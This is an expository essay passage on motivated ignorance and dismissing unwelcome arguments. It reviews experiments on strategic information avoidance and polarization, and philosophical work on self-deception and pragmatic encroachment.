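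If the two possibilities are equally likely, a person who takes the $6 without looking gives the other an average of $3. If she looks, and chooses whatever gives him $5, she earns $5.50 on average. Looking costs her an average of 50 cents and gains him $2, but only if she would act on what she learned. A completely selfish person has no reason to press the button, so not pressing it doesn't by itself show that someone is avoiding the truth. Testing for avoidance requires comparing the two versions.

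| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| People included in the analysis | 35 | 213 |
| Took the $6 when they could see that it hurt the other | 27% | 17% |
| Took the $6 when it hurt the other but they had to click to know | 63% | 55% |

In both studies, more than a third of people seem to have used their ignorance as an excuse. In the repeat, unlike in the original, the money went to a children's hospital and everybody made both kinds of choice. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) also confirmed the original result when the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what, so the participants weren't only trying to impress them. The average effect across the literature is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and finds that 40 per cent avoided easily available information, which reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

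Ahumada and colleagues also repeated experiments on two other excuses. In one, people valued a gift to charity less when there was a small risk that it wouldn't arrive, but only if they could keep money for themselves instead. In the other, people who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe that the partner was corrupt. Both effects appeared again but were weaker. People who used ignorance as an excuse were no more likely to use either of the others. The samples were small, and people may limit how many excuses they make in front of one experimenter. Still, the result is a reason to test each decision to ignore something separately, rather than assume that a person who was honest about one was honest about the next.

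In 2017 the psychologists Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl asked Americans on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate to choose between reading statements from their own side for a chance to win $7 and reading statements from the other side for a chance to win $10. A majority on each side chose their own side's statements, giving up the chance at the larger prize. Across all the psychologists' studies, which included 2,417 people, liberals and conservatives were about equally reluctant to hear from each other, and this wasn't because they already knew what the other side thought.

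The refusals are easier to interpret in the button experiment than in this one, because clicking a button takes no effort but reading a page of opposing opinions does. Participants here also gave up only a chance of an extra $3 by refusing. An official might also reasonably refuse a "free" summary because she doesn't trust its author, or because she knows that well-written summaries persuade her whether or not they are right. She should then be willing to let someone else choose the author, and to turn down summaries from her own side too.

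### Reopening the question and staying unsure

A person who sets an argument aside to save time loses something if the argument was sound, so she should want to know when to return to it. She can show this by setting a reopening condition, an event that would make her reconsider. A person who wants never to return to the argument has no reason to set one. The shipowner, for example, could have resolved to order a survey if the crew reported a new leak or another ship from the same yard sank. Public bodies do something similar when they announce their limits in advance and allow appeals.

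A reopening condition is easy to fake. An official can promise to reconsider only if every expert in the country changes their mind, or can reserve the right to decide whether the condition has been met. The promise is more credible if someone else can tell when the condition has been met. A long record of such conditions also helps. Suppose an agency has 30 reopening conditions, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being met in a given year. There is only about a 4 per cent chance that none will be met that year, so an agency that reports none has probably set the conditions too high or isn't checking them.

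Growing more confident after setting an argument aside can also be a sign of motivated dismissal. In Kelly's example, having a flight to catch can be a reason to stop thinking about an argument, but not to be surer of one's view. If the shipowner thought in the morning that there was a 10 per cent chance the ship was unsafe, and learned nothing during the day, he should still have thought so in the evening.

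Someone can have good reasons for being very confident before hearing an argument, so high confidence doesn't suggest a motive unless it rose without new evidence. A person can also express doubt without acting on it. The shipowner might have admitted that no one can be certain about a ship and still sent her out. Asking whether he would let his own family sail on her would have revealed more.

None of these tests is reliable alone. Suppose people with a cost-based policy pass each test 90 per cent of the time, and people with a motive for dismissing the argument pass half the time. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the dismissal is motivated should raise it to 56 per cent if the person fails one test, which isn't enough for an accusation. If the tests were independent, passing all five would favour a cost-based policy by about 19 to 1, but they aren't, because an unjustifiably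 high prior can help someone pass several at once.

### Limited minds or strong wishes

These tests check whether a motive affects what people choose to examine, but a motive might also affect how people weigh evidence they have seen. When people with opposite views read the same evidence and move further apart, as the students in the death penalty experiment said they had, observers often blame the readers' wishes. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), tried to separate the effects of wishes from those of limited mental capacity.

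They used a task, designed by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which even an ideal reasoner should sometimes become more extreme. A patient has one of four diseases. Two, AL1 and AL2, are "allozedic", and the other two, HY1 and HY2, are "hypozedic". A test indicates the right disease 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. One group of participants learned that 35 per cent of patients have an allozedic disease, and another group learned that 65 per cent do. Everyone then saw two conflicting test results.

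The ideal answers for the first group can be reproduced by assuming that, out of 1,000 patients, 45 have AL1, 305 have AL2, 395 have HY1 and 255 have HY2. If one test indicates AL1 and the other HY1, probably one of them is right, and HY1 is more likely because it is almost nine times as common. The chance of an allozedic disease therefore falls from 0.35 to 0.17. For the other group, the frequencies are reversed, and the same two results raise it from 0.65 to 0.83. The groups' estimates should therefore diverge, though nobody has reasoned badly. If the tests indicate AL2 and HY2 instead, both groups should move to 0.5.

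The first study included 314 American adults. Some saw results that should have driven the groups apart, others saw results that should have brought them together, and a control group saw results that should have changed nothing.

| Results seen | Ideal response | Moved in that direction | Moved in that direction in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 and HY1 | More certain | 44.8% | 30.5% |
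| AL2 and HY2 | Less certain | 52.7% | 27.6% |

People tended to move in the right direction, but by different amounts. On a scale from −100 to 100, those who should have become less certain fell 32 points relative to the control group. Those who should have become more certain rose only about 2 points, which could easily have been chance. Overall, people polarized much less than ideal reasoners would have.

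Gelpí and colleagues then compared the answers with computer models limited to 2, 10 or 100 hypotheses at once. The two-hypothesis model fitted best, and the answers were about nine times as probable under it as under the ideal model. Considering only two hypotheses could reduce polarization. Someone who considers only AL1 and HY1 sees one result in favor of each and has no reason to change their view. Someone who considers only HY1 and HY2 is already sure that the disease is hypozedic and can't become surer. Limited capacity can therefore make people less extreme, although it made them more extreme in the models where reading takes time or effort.

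Nobody had a reason to prefer one imaginary disease to another, so the second study added a financial motive. Its 1,206 participants read about a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake, a crop pest or a spreading disease. For half of them, one of the two possible kinds of cause would mean a 5 per cent increase in their own taxes. These participants noticed the possible tax increase and rated the problem as affecting them more.

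It did not significantly change how they responded to the test results. The two-hypothesis model again fitted best, and the answers were more than 200 times as probable under it as under any model in which people favoured the hypotheses they wanted to be true. Within the group facing a tax, those who felt most affected moved slightly towards the expensive answer.

There were some signs that motives and politics had affected what people believed before they saw any results. People who felt more affected started out somewhat more certain in the group facing a tax, and less certain in the other group. Liberals and moderates also leaned toward blaming human activity for acid lakes and soil more than the figures justified, while conservatives leaned neither way. Gelpí and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses and treat them as preliminary. They suggest that motives may have more influence on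 which existing beliefs people bring to a question than on how they weigh new evidence.

This is good evidence against the idea that people with something to lose always distort what they read. But an imaginary tax is a weaker motive than protecting a reputation or a marriage. The participants also had no choice about seeing both test results, so the study can't show whether they would have avoided looking. The people who didn't press the button might have responded well to the information behind it.

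### When the argument is unpleasant to read

All the tests rely on separating the burden of checking an argument from the wish that it were wrong, but in practice the two mix. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and thought of more objections to them. In the last of the studies by Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, people expected that listening to the other side would take effort, frustrate them and perhaps damage a relationship. An unwelcome argument can therefore really be a greater burden to examine.

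Suppose two memos are each worth 80 minutes of an official's time. The one whose conclusion she likes would take her 60 minutes to read. The other would take 90, because she would stop to argue with every paragraph. Under the cost rule, she should read the first and skip the second, even though the times differ only because she dislikes the second memo's conclusion. If every discomfort counts as a cost, no dismissal counts as motivated, because people can describe any wish not to hear something as a cost of hearing it.

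She can avoid some of the extra effort by giving each memo 60 minutes and leaving some of her objections for later, or by handing both to an analyst who doesn't care which policy wins and would find them equally tiring. If she hands over only the memo she likes, fatigue doesn't explain her choice.

Discomfort can be a good reason to put off examining an argument, but it is not evidence that the argument is wrong. A man who has just lost his wife may reasonably leave a report on his own health unopened for a week because he couldn't bear to read it now. His distress is a good practical reason to wait if the delay won't affect his treatment, but it gives him no reason to think he is healthy.

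Some philosophers think that practical considerations can also affect what it is rational to believe. On this view, known as pragmatic encroachment, someone needs stronger evidence to believe a claim when being wrong would have serious consequences. Gao argues in *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment* that this view has an awkward consequence, because it seems to make some self-deception rational.

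Gao's example is Allison, who has good evidence that her husband is having an affair and is secretly having one herself. Believing it would hurt her self-esteem and lead her to sue for divorce, and the court would then investigate both of them. If it found that only she had been unfaithful, she would lose half her property. Gao uses a rule from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, by which withholding belief is more rational than believing when

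cost of believing falsely − cost of missing the truth > strength of the evidence

A false belief would be very bad for Allison, and she is in no hurry, so the rule supports leaving the question open. But she also looks like a typical case of self-deception, because she has strong evidence and doesn't want to accept it.

One reply, which Gao attributes to Melanie Sarzano, separates two costs. A woman's pain at believing that her husband is unfaithful is a cost of having the belief, whether or not it is true. Losing half her property is a cost of being wrong. Only the second could make it rational to withhold belief. Gao answers that both may influence the same person, and that sometimes only the cost of error does. A jealous husband may doubt his wife on thin evidence because he is terrified of wrongly trusting her. His doubts only make him miserable, so he isn't believing what is comfortable.

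Gao argues that such people are not ideally rational, because an ideal thinker would respond only to evidence, but that they can meet the standards of bounded rationality. Someone who demands more evidence when a mistake would be dangerous, and settles for less when it wouldn't, uses her limited time well and avoids reckless choices.

This is a good defence of asking for more evidence before acting, but a weaker one of self-deception. Allison can refuse to act on the assumption that her husband is unfaithful while still thinking that he probably is. She avoids the lawsuit without misjudging the evidence, and she will notice if more of it arrives. If she talks herself out of the belief, she also avoids the lawsuit, but she no longer knows what she is protecting herself from. Peirce's man with his head in the sand has a better case when nothing he does could depend on the belief. Peirce's example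 is someone who wrongly expects to go to heaven and will never find out.

The shipowner can't use Gao's defence. Wrongly believing that his ship was safe risked the lives of everyone on board, so the same rule required him to have more evidence before believing it. He avoided worrying about the ship and paying to repair it, but neither the worry nor the repair bill is a consequence of being mistaken.
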